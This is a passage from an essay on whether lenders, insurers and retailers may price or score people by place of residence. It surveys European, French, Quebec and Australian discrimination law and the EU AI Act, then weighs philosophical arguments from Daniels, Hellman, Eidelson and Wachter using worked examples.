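Under the judgment, a firm that uses a scoring model needs evidence for the risk it attributes to an area. The judgment also means that the 2,000 members of group B in the low-income district could complain about the lender's use of district, even though the unequal effect falls mainly on group A. Since January 2024, Britain's Equality Act has given a similar right to people who suffer substantively the same disadvantage as a protected group.

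An insurer that prices by postcode would have a better defence than CHEZ. It usually has claims records, and a somewhat higher premium is less humiliating than a meter on a pole. The objection that most residents had done nothing wrong is harder to apply to insurance, because insurers always charge people partly for what similar customers have done. But the objection is still a reason for the insurer to use individual data where they would work equally well.

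### Disadvantage to one ethnic group or several

A later judgment made indirect discrimination harder to prove. In *Jyske Finans A/S v Ligebehandlingsnævnet* (2017), the Court of Justice considered a Danish lender that asked car-loan applicants for extra identification if their driving licences showed a birthplace outside the EU and four neighbouring countries. Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, had to send a copy of his passport or residence permit, but his Danish-born partner, who applied with him, did not. The lender said it was following anti-money-laundering rules.

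The Court found neither direct nor indirect ethnic discrimination. Ethnic origin depends on several factors, such as language, religion and traditions, so country of birth alone is not enough to presume it. The Court also rejected the argument that the rule put people from outside Europe in general at a disadvantage, because a claimant must show that it disadvantages people of a particular ethnic origin.

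This reasoning could protect many area-level variables from discrimination claims. In a large European city, a score that marks down poor neighbourhoods may disadvantage immigrants from dozens of countries without affecting any one ethnic group in particular. It seems too strict to find no ethnic disadvantage in such a case, because harming many minorities is no fairer than harming one.

The Court has since softened its position in a case about Danish public housing. Danish law requires plans to reduce the share of public family housing in certain poor areas where more than half the residents have been "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" for five years. Tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen challenged the termination of their leases. *Prohibition of discrimination* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) summarises the ruling of December 2025, in which the Court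 said that a disadvantage need not affect only one ethnic origin, and that a criterion covering several ethnic origins can even amount to direct discrimination.

The Court also suggested comparing these areas with others that have similar social and economic problems but fewer immigrants. This resembles an auditor's test that holds legitimate factors fixed. Tenants in the areas with more immigrants appeared more likely to lose their homes, and poverty could not explain the difference. The Court left it to the Danish court to decide whether the law discriminated and, if the discrimination was indirect, whether Denmark could justify it.

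### Insurance factors that correlate with sex

EU law deals more explicitly with proxies for sex in insurance. Since December 2012, insurers have not been allowed to charge women and men different premiums for new contracts because of their sex. Under European Commission guidelines, insurers may still use a factor that correlates with sex if it is a risk factor in its own right. Their example is engine size, which can affect car insurance prices even if men tend to drive more powerful cars.

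The guidelines do not specify a statistical test, but the coefficient shift would be a natural choice. But the insurer needs to know customers' sex to run this test, and Boonen and colleagues note that many EU insurers have stopped collecting that information because of the ban.

### The Finnish credit score

Finland's tribunal ruled against Svea Ekonomi, a company that had refused credit to a man in a sparsely populated area. It found direct discrimination on several grounds, according to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021). The tribunal therefore did not need a theory of proxies. The European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* dates the decision to 21 March 2018.

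Finland's Non-Discrimination Act has a list of protected grounds that includes age, origin and language, among others, and ends with "other personal characteristics". Place of residence could therefore count as a protected ground in itself. A separate law covers sex discrimination.

The tribunal objected that the company had relied on group statistics without assessing the man's own ability to pay. AlgorithmWatch reports that he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. Neighbourhood income weakly predicts a resident's own income, so the tribunal went too far in saying that nobody can infer a person's ability to repay from where they live, even statistically. The company's failure to ask about his income is a stronger basis for the decision.

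Svea Ekonomi defended its methods on economic grounds. Its country manager told the broadcaster MTV Uutiset that place of residence was only one part of an overall assessment and that similar scoring was very common in the industry. The tribunal ordered the company to stop within six months or pay €100,000. The company said it would appeal but did not, so no higher court has reviewed the tribunal's reasoning.

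The ruling probably does not ban area-level variables altogether. The company had combined place of residence with three other personal characteristics, and had no information about the man's finances except that he had no defaults. A lender that used neighbourhood income as a small correction to an applicant's verified income and payment record would have a stronger case. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who had brought the case, holds that statistical data must not outweigh individual facts. Before the ruling, MTV Uutiset reported her warning that scoring by residence could allow indirect ethnic discrimination.

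### Place of residence in EU credit law and in France

Langenbucher notes that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for a new consumer credit directive was the first to explicitly ban discrimination in this field. The final directive, adopted in 2023, forbids credit conditions that discriminate by nationality, place of residence or any ground in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including social origin and property. Lenders may still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them. The rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026. Their drafters were probably thinking mainly of people who live in another member state, but the wording does not exclude neighbourhoods.

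French law is clearer because it lists place of residence as a protected ground. In 2009 La Courneuve, a poor suburb of Paris, complained to the national equality body that its residents faced discrimination because of their address. France added place of residence to the list in 2014. In 2016 it added "particular vulnerability resulting from [a person's] economic situation", if that vulnerability is apparent or known to the person who discriminates. In 2017 it added the location of a person's bank, partly to help residents of overseas territories whose cheques businesses had refused.

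Place of residence is itself a protected ground in France, so an applicant who gets a worse price because of her postcode does not have to show that postcode is a proxy for ethnicity. But the civil law on discrimination allows differences in access to goods and services if they serve a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means. This exception covers place of residence and economic vulnerability, but not ethnic origin. An insurer could use it to defend prices based on local theft rates, and a lender could use it to defend refusing a loan that an applicant cannot afford.

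In France, it is also a crime to refuse a good or service, or attach a condition to it, because of a protected ground. The maximum penalty for an individual is normally three years in prison and a fine of €45,000. The criminal code makes an exception for place of residence when the person supplying the service is in manifest danger, such as a courier who faces a threat of attack. It also permits measures that favour residents of particular areas to promote equal treatment.

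It is unclear whether "known" economic vulnerability includes poverty that a model infers from an address. If a lender's program gives a low weight to applicants from poor districts, the lender may never learn that a particular applicant is poor. The place-of-residence ground avoids this problem because the lender knows the address.

Although French law protects place of residence, car insurers in France still commonly vary their prices by area, and there seems to be no leading French judgment on whether a credit or insurance score may use location. Because of this protection, an insurer may have to justify a location variable even in a town where ethnic groups are evenly spread.

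### Social condition in Quebec

Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms forbids any "distinction, exclusion or preference" based on "social condition", along with race, sex, language and other grounds. Private firms may not use these grounds to refuse goods or services that they ordinarily offer to the public, and they may not put discriminatory terms in contracts.

The Charter does not define social condition. Quebec's courts and its human rights tribunal have understood it as a person's standing in society, which depends partly on income, occupation and education and partly on how other people regard them. Most of the well-known cases concern landlords who turned away people on welfare. The tribunal has allowed landlords to check whether an applicant can pay the rent, but not to assume that she cannot because she receives welfare.

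The same distinction would suit credit scoring. A lender could refuse someone whose income is too low for the repayments, but would find it harder to defend a lower score for everyone from a poor neighbourhood, including those who can easily repay. A claimant would still have to persuade the tribunal that the score put her at a disadvantage because of her social condition and not just her address, which the Charter does not list as a prohibited ground.

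The Charter's insurance exception lets insurers use age, sex or civil status if this is warranted and based on actuarial data (statistics about risk). They may also use health. The exception does not mention social condition, so read literally, it gives an insurer no defence for charging poor people more because they claim more often. As in France, there seems to be no leading judgment that applies this to neighbourhood income.

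### Australia's exemption for actuarial data

Australia has similar exceptions, but neither place of residence nor poverty is a protected characteristic under federal law. Federal laws on sex, age and disability discrimination let insurers treat people differently based on actuarial or statistical data if both the reliance on the data and the difference in treatment are reasonable. The disability and age laws also require insurers to consider other relevant factors. If an insurer has no suitable data and cannot reasonably get any, these two laws let it rely on the other factors alone. The age law has a comparable exception for credit.

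An insurer has to be able to produce its evidence. In *Ingram v QBE Insurance* (2015), a tribunal in the state of Victoria considered a travel policy that excluded all claims related to mental illness. QBE had used the exclusion to reject a claim from a student who had cancelled a school trip because of depression. The tribunal found against QBE, which could not show that it had based the exclusion on suitable data when it wrote the policy. The tribunal applied state law, which had an exception similar to the federal one.

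Australia's Racial Discrimination Act 1975 has no exception for actuarial data. This matters for remoteness because nearly half the residents of very remote areas are Indigenous. If an Indigenous customer challenged a surcharge on remote addresses as indirect discrimination, the insurer's statistics would be evidence on whether the surcharge was reasonable, not an automatic defence. But the customer would probably have to prove that it was unreasonable, whereas in Europe the insurer would have to justify it.

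In December 2022 the Australian Human Rights Commission and the Actuaries Institute published guidance on AI in insurance pricing and underwriting. It warns insurers not to rely on removing protected attributes, and advises them to test and monitor their models and keep evidence for any exception they rely on. The guidance is not binding and sets no numerical limit on unequal prices.

An earlier technical paper, published by the Commission and several partners in 2020, simulated an energy retailer that used a model to choose which customers to offer a contract. The paper showed how past inequality, or too little data about Indigenous customers, could make the model unfair. It suggested collecting better data, choosing a more suitable model, changing what the model predicts or adjusting its decisions directly.

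### Credit and insurance under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates how firms build and use some scoring models, whether or not anyone has complained. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance are also high-risk. The high-risk list leaves out shop prices, as well as car and home insurance, where location variables are especially common.

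The developer of a high-risk system must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. It must also document the system and make human oversight possible. Before using one of these credit or insurance systems, a bank or insurer must assess its effects on fundamental rights. People who receive a significant adverse decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. None of these duties bans postcodes or sets a maximum gap between ethnic groups.

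The EU AI Act may not cover simple models. European Commission guidelines from 2025 exclude some long-established uses of linear and logistic regression from the definition of AI. The guidelines are not binding, and it is disputed whether they exclude ordinary credit scorecards. If they do, a lender could avoid the Act's duties by using a simple model, even one that relies on a proxy as heavily as a complex model would.

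The EU postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems shortly before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, and the duties for stand-alone systems, including those used for credit scoring and for life and health insurance, now start on 2 December 2027. The Act also exempts systems already on the market, generally until the developer changes their design significantly. An existing score could therefore remain outside the new rules for years, although discrimination law already applies to it.

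The amendments also make it easier to test for bias. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, for this purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this permission to the firms that use these systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems, such as car insurers.

The conditions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of *Article 4a* are strict. A firm may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must limit access, record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It also may not give other parties access to the data. This could prevent a lender from sharing customers' ethnicity with an outside auditor, even though an independent audit would be more credible than the lender's own.

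The AI Act does not require firms outside the high-risk categories to run these tests. A car insurer may check whether its postcode variable acts as a proxy for ethnicity, but Article 4a states explicitly that the wider permission creates no obligation to look for bias.

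## Ethical arguments for and against permitting these variables

Countries regulate these variables differently partly because people disagree about what fairness requires. Some think a firm may charge each customer what it expects that customer to cost. Others think nobody should pay more because of where they live, what their neighbours did or what other people did to them in the past. The philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen separates whether private discrimination is wrong from whether people have a right to engage in it anyway. A surcharge could be unfair even if the law should allow it.

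### The accuracy argument

The main argument for using facts about place comes from insurance. The economist Kenneth Arrow called a price actuarially fair if each member of an insurance pool pays their own expected costs, according to *Better Together?* (2021). In 1987 Clifford and Iuculano turned this definition into a moral claim. They defended insurers that tested applicants for HIV and refused those at high risk, and wrote that insurers have a responsibility to charge people according to their risk. The philosopher Norman Daniels reconstructs and criticises their argument in *Insurability and the HIV Epidemic* (Daniels, 1990). A version for facts about place has four premises:

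1. A firm may charge each customer the cost it expects to bear for that customer.
2. Facts about place improve its estimate of that cost, even if it already has data on the individual.
3. If it ignores these facts, low-cost customers pay part of the cost of high-cost ones.
4. It is unfair to make them do so.

Daniels thinks the first premise confuses an accurate price with a just one. The two would be the same only if people were entitled to profit from any trait that makes them cheap to insure, and few people accept this for race or sex. Insurers don't treat accuracy as a duty either. They use a fact when doing so is profitable, whereas a duty might require them to look for every fact that predicts cost, for example by paying for research into genetic tests.

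A weaker version of the premise survives this criticism. Heath (2007), in *Reasonable Restrictions on Underwriting*, agrees that the usual defences of risk-based pricing go too far, because they would give insurers much more freedom than most other businesses. But he accepts charging by risk in general, except where other important social goods are at stake. Heras, Pradier and Teira (2024), in *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness*, argue instead that a price is fair if both sides agree to it when they are equally uncertain about the insured event. This standard seems to support a flood premium if both sides can read the same flood map, but not a price based on information that only the insurer has.

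The second premise is often true, but the extra accuracy can come from a protected attribute. In the two-district example, 2 of the district's 8 points come from its correlation with ethnic group. If it is wrong for a lender to charge people differently because of their ethnic group, it seems wrong to do so by guessing their group from their address. Daniels mentions a real case in which some insurers tried to infer applicants' sexual orientation from their occupation and marital status to estimate their risk of AIDS. The lender could reply that group membership only stands in for savings, which it may legitimately consider. That is a good reason to measure savings, but it doesn't justify treating someone with ample savings as if she had none.

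A customer's expected cost also depends on what the lender knows. A member of group B in the low-income district has a predicted default risk of 8.4% if the lender knows nothing about her, 12.4% if it knows only her district, and 10% if it also knows her group. Each figure is accurate given that information. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that actuarial fairness is not a practical standard for judging personalised risk models.

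This also weakens the third premise, because using the district changes who subsidises whom without ending the subsidy. If the lender uses it, people in the high-income district no longer pay for defaults in the low-income one. But the 2,000 members of group B in the low-income district now pay for a risk 2.4 points above their group's actual rate there, mostly to cover their neighbours' defaults.

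Defenders of risk-based pricing also point to adverse selection, the loss of low-risk customers. This reason is practical and has little to do with what anyone deserves. *Better Together?* notes that adverse selection pushes insurers to charge high-risk people more even if their risk is not their fault. It is less of a problem if customers have to buy the product and every firm follows the same rule, as could happen with compulsory car insurance. It is more serious for loans, because nobody has to borrow.

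The fourth premise conflicts with the idea of solidarity. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* distinguishes three kinds, following Lehtonen and Liukko. In chance solidarity, people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck. In risk solidarity, low-risk people subsidise high-risk ones. In income solidarity, the subsidy goes to people with little money. Private insurance usually involves only chance solidarity. Daniels argues that health insurance must also include risk solidarity, because illness limits people's opportunities and nobody deserves their inherited risk of disease.

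His argument probably extends to some other products. A person who can't afford car insurance may be unable to get to work, and a person who can't get a mortgage or a tenancy may have nowhere suitable to live. The argument is much weaker for a loan to buy a television. More precise pricing also makes the conflict worse. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (2026) notes that finer risk classes can widen the differences in premiums between groups and make cover unaffordable for some people. But even if everyone should have access to an essential good, that doesn't mean each seller must charge everyone the same price, because the state could pay the difference.

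### The access argument

Equifax defends its use of area data for people with thin files as a form of inclusion. Its argument can be put like this:

1. A lender that knows little about an applicant will often refuse them.
2. Area data let the lender identify some of these applicants as good risks.
3. Those applicants are better off with a loan.
4. Lenders should therefore be free to use area data for people with thin files.

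The first premise is true of only some lenders, and this makes a large difference. Suppose the two-district lender can learn nothing about its applicants except their district.

| Highest default risk the lender accepts | Without district data | With district data | Effect on group A | Effect on group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Refuses everyone | Approves the high-income district | 14% gain access | 69% gain access |
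| 10% | Approves everyone | Refuses the low-income district | 86% lose access | 31% lose access |

When a cautious lender uses area data, the data only help applicants, although they help group B far more. If the lender would otherwise have approved everyone, using the same data only excludes people. A rule that lets area data raise an applicant's chances but never lower them would prevent this exclusion, as long as the lender does not become stricter to compensate.

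The third premise fails if the borrower cannot repay. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) describes a bank that relaxes its criteria to offer more mortgages to Black applicants. If many of the new borrowers default and lose their homes, they may be worse off than if the bank had refused them. This objection applies to approving high-risk applicants, not to using area data to find low-risk ones.

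The conclusion also assumes that the lender has no better way to learn about the applicant. *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) says that lenders should not give up the goal of widening access to credit, and suggests that they might look at rent and utility payments. It warns that discrimination may affect these records too. Even so, a record of paid rent is evidence of the applicant's own conduct, and it can help a reliable tenant whose score would be lower if it were based on data about her poor neighbourhood.

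### Being judged by one's neighbours

Many people object to area-level variables for a simpler reason, which does not depend on race or poverty:

1. Firms ought to treat people as individuals.
2. A firm that scores someone by her neighbours' behaviour does not treat her as an individual.
3. Firms should therefore not score people in this way.

An obvious objection to requiring firms to treat people as individuals is that all prediction relies on information about other people. A lender that refuses someone because she missed three payments does so because other borrowers who missed three payments went on to default. If treating people as individuals meant never generalising, no firm could score anyone. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, agrees that the requirement does not rule out generalising. He bases it on respect for people's autonomy, their capacity to decide for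 themselves how to live.

*Theory of Artificial Immutability*, by the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, describes Eidelson's view that a decision-maker must pay reasonable attention to any evidence of the choices a person has made, and must recognise that she can choose differently in future. A borrower's own missed payments, unlike her neighbours', are usually evidence of her choices, though illness or job loss can also cause them.

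Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that statistical discrimination violates any right to be treated as an individual. As Wachter reports, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that statistics can give a more accurate or more favourable judgement of a person, and that gathering individual information takes time and money. Eidelson partly accepts the point about time and money, because he requires attention only to reasonably available information.

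The argument therefore depends on what the firm could easily have found out. It counts strongly against Svea Ekonomi, which refused credit to a man in Finland without asking about his income, but much less against a lender that relies mainly on an applicant's own records.

### Lack of choice over where to live

Luck egalitarianism, a view associated with Ronald Dworkin and G. A. Cohen, holds that nobody should be worse off because of things they did not choose or that were not their fault. Applied to place, it gives this argument:

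1. It is unfair to make people worse off because of something they did not choose.
2. Many people have little choice over where they live.
3. It is therefore unfair to charge those people more because of where they live.

Good evidence supports the second premise. Poor households cannot afford most neighbourhoods, and Reardon and colleagues' findings suggest that Black households have narrower options than white households with the same income. But the premise is not true of everyone. Someone who buys a second home on an eroding beach has chosen the risk, and a pricing model cannot easily distinguish her from a neighbour who inherited his only home.

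A well-known problem with the first premise is that people do not choose their age either, yet few object when a car insurer charges a 19-year-old more or when the law forbids a child to work. One reply is that age affects everyone in turn. Daniels makes a similar point about health care, where working adults pay for children and the elderly. This looks unfair in any one year but much fairer over a whole life. A driver who pays more at 19 will pay less at 40, whereas someone born in a poor district may pay more for her postcode all her life.

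This reply distinguishes age from place, but it does not fully defend the premise. A person with an inherited illness never grows out of it, yet a life insurer that charges her more may be acting reasonably. Nor is choice a sufficient reason to charge someone more. Wachter reports the objection that people can change their religion or avoid pregnancy but should not have to do so to get fair treatment. Lack of choice is best understood as one reason against a surcharge, which matters more when the surcharge is large and the product is essential.

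### Compounding injustice

Hellman's argument looks at how people came to be in a high-risk group. She found an early form of the idea in a 1969 case about paper workers, which she discusses in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017). A federal appeals court had struck down a seniority system that kept African-American workers out of better-paid jobs. Her argument, applied to place, is:

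1. A firm compounds an injustice if it treats a victim worse because of the injustice or its direct effects, and so adds to the harm.
2. The fact that an action would compound an injustice is a moral reason against it.
3. Some people live in poor or remote places because of past injustice.
4. Firms therefore have a moral reason not to treat those people worse because of where they live.

One of her examples is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse who applies for life insurance. Abuse victims are more likely to die during the term of the policy, so an accurate price would be higher. If the insurer charges that price, the abuse costs Amy money as well as hurting her. In another, Darnell has a low salary because of job discrimination. A lender stops using salary because of its racial effect, and uses credit history, health and marital status instead. But discrimination may have affected all three,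 so the lender may still compound the injustice.

The argument applies even when the data are accurate. Hellman distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate, such as biased performance reviews, from injustice that the data record accurately, such as low wages caused by discrimination. Better data would fix only the first problem. Even if an auditor removed the whole proxy effect from the two-district model, her objection might still apply to the remaining 6 points.

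Eidelson doubts that the first two premises identify a separate wrong. He imagines a state that uses a personality test to decide which prisoners to release early. One prisoner scores badly because he was abused as a child. The state would use the test even in a world without child abuse, so Eidelson thinks it owes this prisoner no more than it owes others who are equally dangerous and badly off. He accepts that exploiting an injustice can be wrong, since it may express acceptance of the injustice, but he thinks a firm exploits an injustice only if the criterion is useful because of it. In her published reply, Hellman maintained her view and suggested that she and Eidelson may have different intuitions.

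Eidelson's distinction is useful for variables about place. Suppose the groups in the two-district example live apart because landlords once refused to rent to group A. The 2 points that come from the correlation with group membership are useful to the lender only because of that segregation, so charging for them looks like exploitation. Charging for the other 6 points does not look like exploitation if they reflect local job losses that would raise defaults whoever lived there.

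The third premise is hard to apply because a lender rarely knows why a given applicant lives where she does. Hellman replies that people always have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the more likely it is that injustice explains the pattern, the stronger the reason against using the variable. She leaves open whether firms should also avoid compounding misfortune that doesn't result from injustice, such as growing up in a family of criminals. If they should, the argument covers far more people and becomes harder to act on.

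Hellman argues that the reason against compounding injustice must be weighed against the firm's reasons for pricing accurately, and she accepts that it may help only applicants who fall just short of the usual standard. In Amy's case, Hellman thinks it should outweigh the firm's reasons.

Eidelson prefers an argument based on future effects. When race predicts wealth, jobs and housing, employers and lenders use race and its proxies to judge people. Members of the disadvantaged group then have less reason to invest in skills, which reinforces the pattern. Even accurate models strengthen it. They also tend to miss good candidates from disadvantaged groups, because these candidates resemble poor performers more closely than other good candidates do. On this view, the case for changing a model depends on whether the change would weaken the pattern, not on how the pattern arose. But a change that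 leads to many defaults could strengthen the pattern, so the argument depends on predictions that are hard to check.

### Groups that people cannot see or leave

Wachter is concerned with people whom a model puts at a disadvantage without using any protected attribute. She gives the example of Dutch insurers that charge more for flats with certain combinations of numbers and letters in the address, such as 4A. Her argument is roughly this:

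1. Discrimination law aims to let people plan their lives and obtain basic goods, such as jobs, loans and housing.
2. People can do this only if they can understand and influence the criteria that firms use.
3. Some AI systems sort people into groups that they cannot see, understand or leave.
4. Belonging to such a group can therefore harm people in the same way as discrimination, and the law should protect them.

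Sandra Wachter uses the term "artificial immutability" for traits that are fixed in practice even though nobody was born with them. It can arise in five ways: the firm may keep its criteria secret, describe them too vaguely, or keep changing them; the data may come from behaviour that people do not control or notice; or the groups may correspond to nothing that people have a word for.

An ordinary postcode variable has few of these features. People know their postcode, it rarely changes, and they can usually guess whether lenders regard the area as poor. A location embedding fits the description much better, because its numbers have no everyday meaning and the firm can change them all by retraining the network. A customer could in theory improve a bad score by moving, but she would not know which areas score better.

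Publishing the criteria would help only if people could act on them. Wachter gives the example of a job interview in which software tracks candidates' eye movements, which they cannot control even if they know about the software. A lender might object that people can manipulate any criterion they can influence. This is a fair objection to scoring applicants on whether they type in capital letters, which some lenders have reportedly done to judge creditworthiness. It is less persuasive for income or debts, because someone who improves these actually becomes a better risk.

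A more serious objection to the second premise is that some unchangeable traits, such as a pilot's eyesight, are proper grounds for a decision. Wachter accepts this and does not try to settle when such criteria are justified. Her theory therefore identifies variables that need a justification but does not determine which ones to ban. She proposes requiring firms to justify them in advance by explaining why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is reliable.

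Clear and stable criteria can still be unjust. The redlining maps of the 1930s, for example, were easy to understand. Wachter addresses this by requiring criteria to be ethically acceptable as well as transparent, stable and connected to the decision, but what counts as acceptable then depends on the other arguments.

### Charging the poor more

Some people think it is wrong to charge the poor more whatever the effect on any ethnic group. Eidelson's idea of "prioritarian regard", which draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, provides a basis for this view. He does not apply it to neighbourhood prices, but it is easy to extend:

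1. When a choice affects other people, we should prefer not to make things worse for those who are already worse off through no fault of their own.
2. Higher prices in poor neighbourhoods make things worse for such people.
3. There is therefore a moral reason against charging those prices.

This argument does not depend on a history of injustice or a comparison between ethnic groups, so it applies to a poor white family in a poor white town as much as to anyone else. Its weakest point is the second premise, because neighbourhood income is an unreliable guide to personal income. If the two-district lender stops using district in its model, prices fall for everyone in the low-income district and rise for everyone in the high-income one. The lower prices reach 3,800 low earners but also 1,200 high earners, and 500 low earners in the high-income district pay more. Most of the benefit goes to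 low earners, but a subsidy based on personal income would target them better.

The first premise also leaves open who should help, and how. Eidelson points out that an employer might do more good by keeping its usual criteria and giving the money it saves to people who are truly badly off. The same is true of a lender. But few firms would give the money away, so the alternative to a fairer price may be no help at all.

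The argument also applies to a person's own income. A lender that never disadvantaged anyone for being poor would have to lend to people who could not repay. But concern for the poor does not require such loans, because they would often make the borrower worse off. That concern gives more reason to object to expensive loans for poor people who would repay, and to high insurance premiums for poor people who are careful.

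### Four cases

The table applies these arguments to an insurance premium for a house in a flood zone, a loan priced on neighbours' defaults, a delivery surcharge for a remote Indigenous community, and a landlord's refusal to rent to a large family.

| Argument | Flood zone | Neighbours' defaults | Remote delivery | Large family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *For permission* | | | | |
| Accuracy | Strong | Weak if better data exist | Supports only the extra cost | Weak |
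| Access | Some force if insurers would otherwise leave | Strong if the lender would otherwise refuse | Some force if the seller would otherwise not deliver | None |
| *Against permission* | | | | |
| Judged by neighbours | Does not apply | Strong | Does not apply | Some force |
| Lack of choice | Varies | Often strong | Varies | Some force |
| Compounding injustice | Depends on local history | Often strong | Often strong | Depends on the family |
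| Artificial immutability | Weak if the map is public | Strong if the method is secret | Weak | Weak if the rule is public |
| Charging the poor more | Varies | Usually strong | Usually strong | Usually strong |

The case for permission is strongest for a flood-zone premium, because a house's position directly affects the expected damage. Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz note that insurers also charge by risk to encourage customers to reduce it, and a high premium may discourage people from building by the river or persuade them to raise their floors. The earlier example, in which one ethnic group lives on the low ground because others kept it off the higher ground, is harder. The premium would pass a test for proxies, but on Hellman's account it compounds an injustice. Eidelson would probably disagree, since height above the river would predict flood damage even in a perfectly just society. Either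 way, an inaccurately low premium would leave residents in danger, so flood defences or help with moving would be a better remedy.

Pricing a loan by the defaults of an applicant's neighbours is much harder to justify. The applicant did not cause those defaults and cannot prevent them, so a higher price gives her no useful incentive. Wachter mentions a similar practice in which lenders reject people whose Facebook friends have defaulted. If the lender could ask for bank statements, accuracy is a weak reason to rely on neighbours. But if the applicant has no financial record and the lender would otherwise refuse her, a loan at a higher price may still be better than none.

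Suppose a retailer adds a A$60 surcharge to parcels sent to a remote Indigenous community. Delivery costs the retailer A$45 there and A$10 in the city, so the accuracy argument supports A$35 of the surcharge. The other A$25 comes from a lack of competition, and none of the arguments for permitting these variables supports it.

Even the A$35 is a heavy burden on people with low incomes. Some communities are where they are because governments or missions moved people there, which is the kind of history that concerns Hellman. Others are on land that their residents have strong cultural reasons not to leave. They could move, but asking them to do so for cheaper parcels is like asking someone to change religion. The retailer's costs are real, however, so it is better to ask who should pay them. Australia already spreads such costs for standard letters by charging the same postage to any address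 in the country.

Suppose a letting agent's scoring program marks down large households, and a couple with five children are refused a four-bedroom house that they can afford. More people may cause more wear, but a landlord can deal with that through a deposit or slightly higher rent. A refusal leaves the family without the home, however careful they are. Having children is partly a choice, but as with pregnancy, people should not have to give it up to get housing. Because household size also differs between ethnic groups, such refusals can reinforce the patterns that worry Eidelson. A landlord would have a good reason to refuse seven people who wanted a one-bedroom flat, but no score is needed to identify overcrowding.

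### Whether firms or the state should pay

If a firm may not charge some customers their full expected cost, somebody else has to pay the difference. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander argued in *What Makes Wrongful Discrimination Wrong* (1992) that the firm should not have to pay it. According to Wachter's summary, Alexander accepts that the problem is real but thinks that making decision-makers bear the full cost of past injustice is too burdensome. He thinks reparations should cover that cost, and that firms should not have to ignore accurate statistics in the meantime.

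Hellman replies in effect that a firm bears some responsibility for the harm, because it chooses its own criteria and its choice adds to that harm. She does not expect it to bankrupt itself. It could spread the cost by charging all its customers slightly more, but an insurer that did this alone would lose customers to its rivals. She therefore thinks a law may have to bind every insurer. By 2015, 42 American states had passed laws restricting at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic abuse.

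How much this costs other customers depends on the size of the group. Suppose an insurer covers 5,000 homes, of which 100 are in a flood zone. Expected flood damage is $3,000 a year for each of those 100 homes and $100 for each of the rest. A single price of $158 would cover the expected damage, so customers outside the flood zone would each pay $58 more. In the two-district example, half the borrowers live in the low-income district. If each default costs the lender $5,000, dropping district from the model would add $200 to the cost of each loan in the high-income district, while neutralising it would add $50.

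Daniels's work suggests that taxes would often be fairer than higher prices. He argues that society has a duty to protect people's opportunities, and that an income-based tax is a reasonable way to fund that protection. If firms recover the cost through prices instead, a poor customer in a low-risk area pays as much towards it as a rich one. In a just health system that combined public and private insurance, healthy people would still help to pay for the sick through their taxes, so accurate private premiums would save them much less than they might think. The point about who pays applies to any essential product, although his argument concerns health care.

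One reasonable approach is to make firms responsible for proxy effects and the state responsible for real differences in cost. The two-district lender would remove the 2 points that come from ethnic group and could keep charging for the other 6, while the state helped people who could not afford an essential loan. But governments often do not provide this help. People in the low-income district then bear the cost unless firms spread it among their customers, and Alexander's reason for sparing firms is less convincing when no one is offering reparations.
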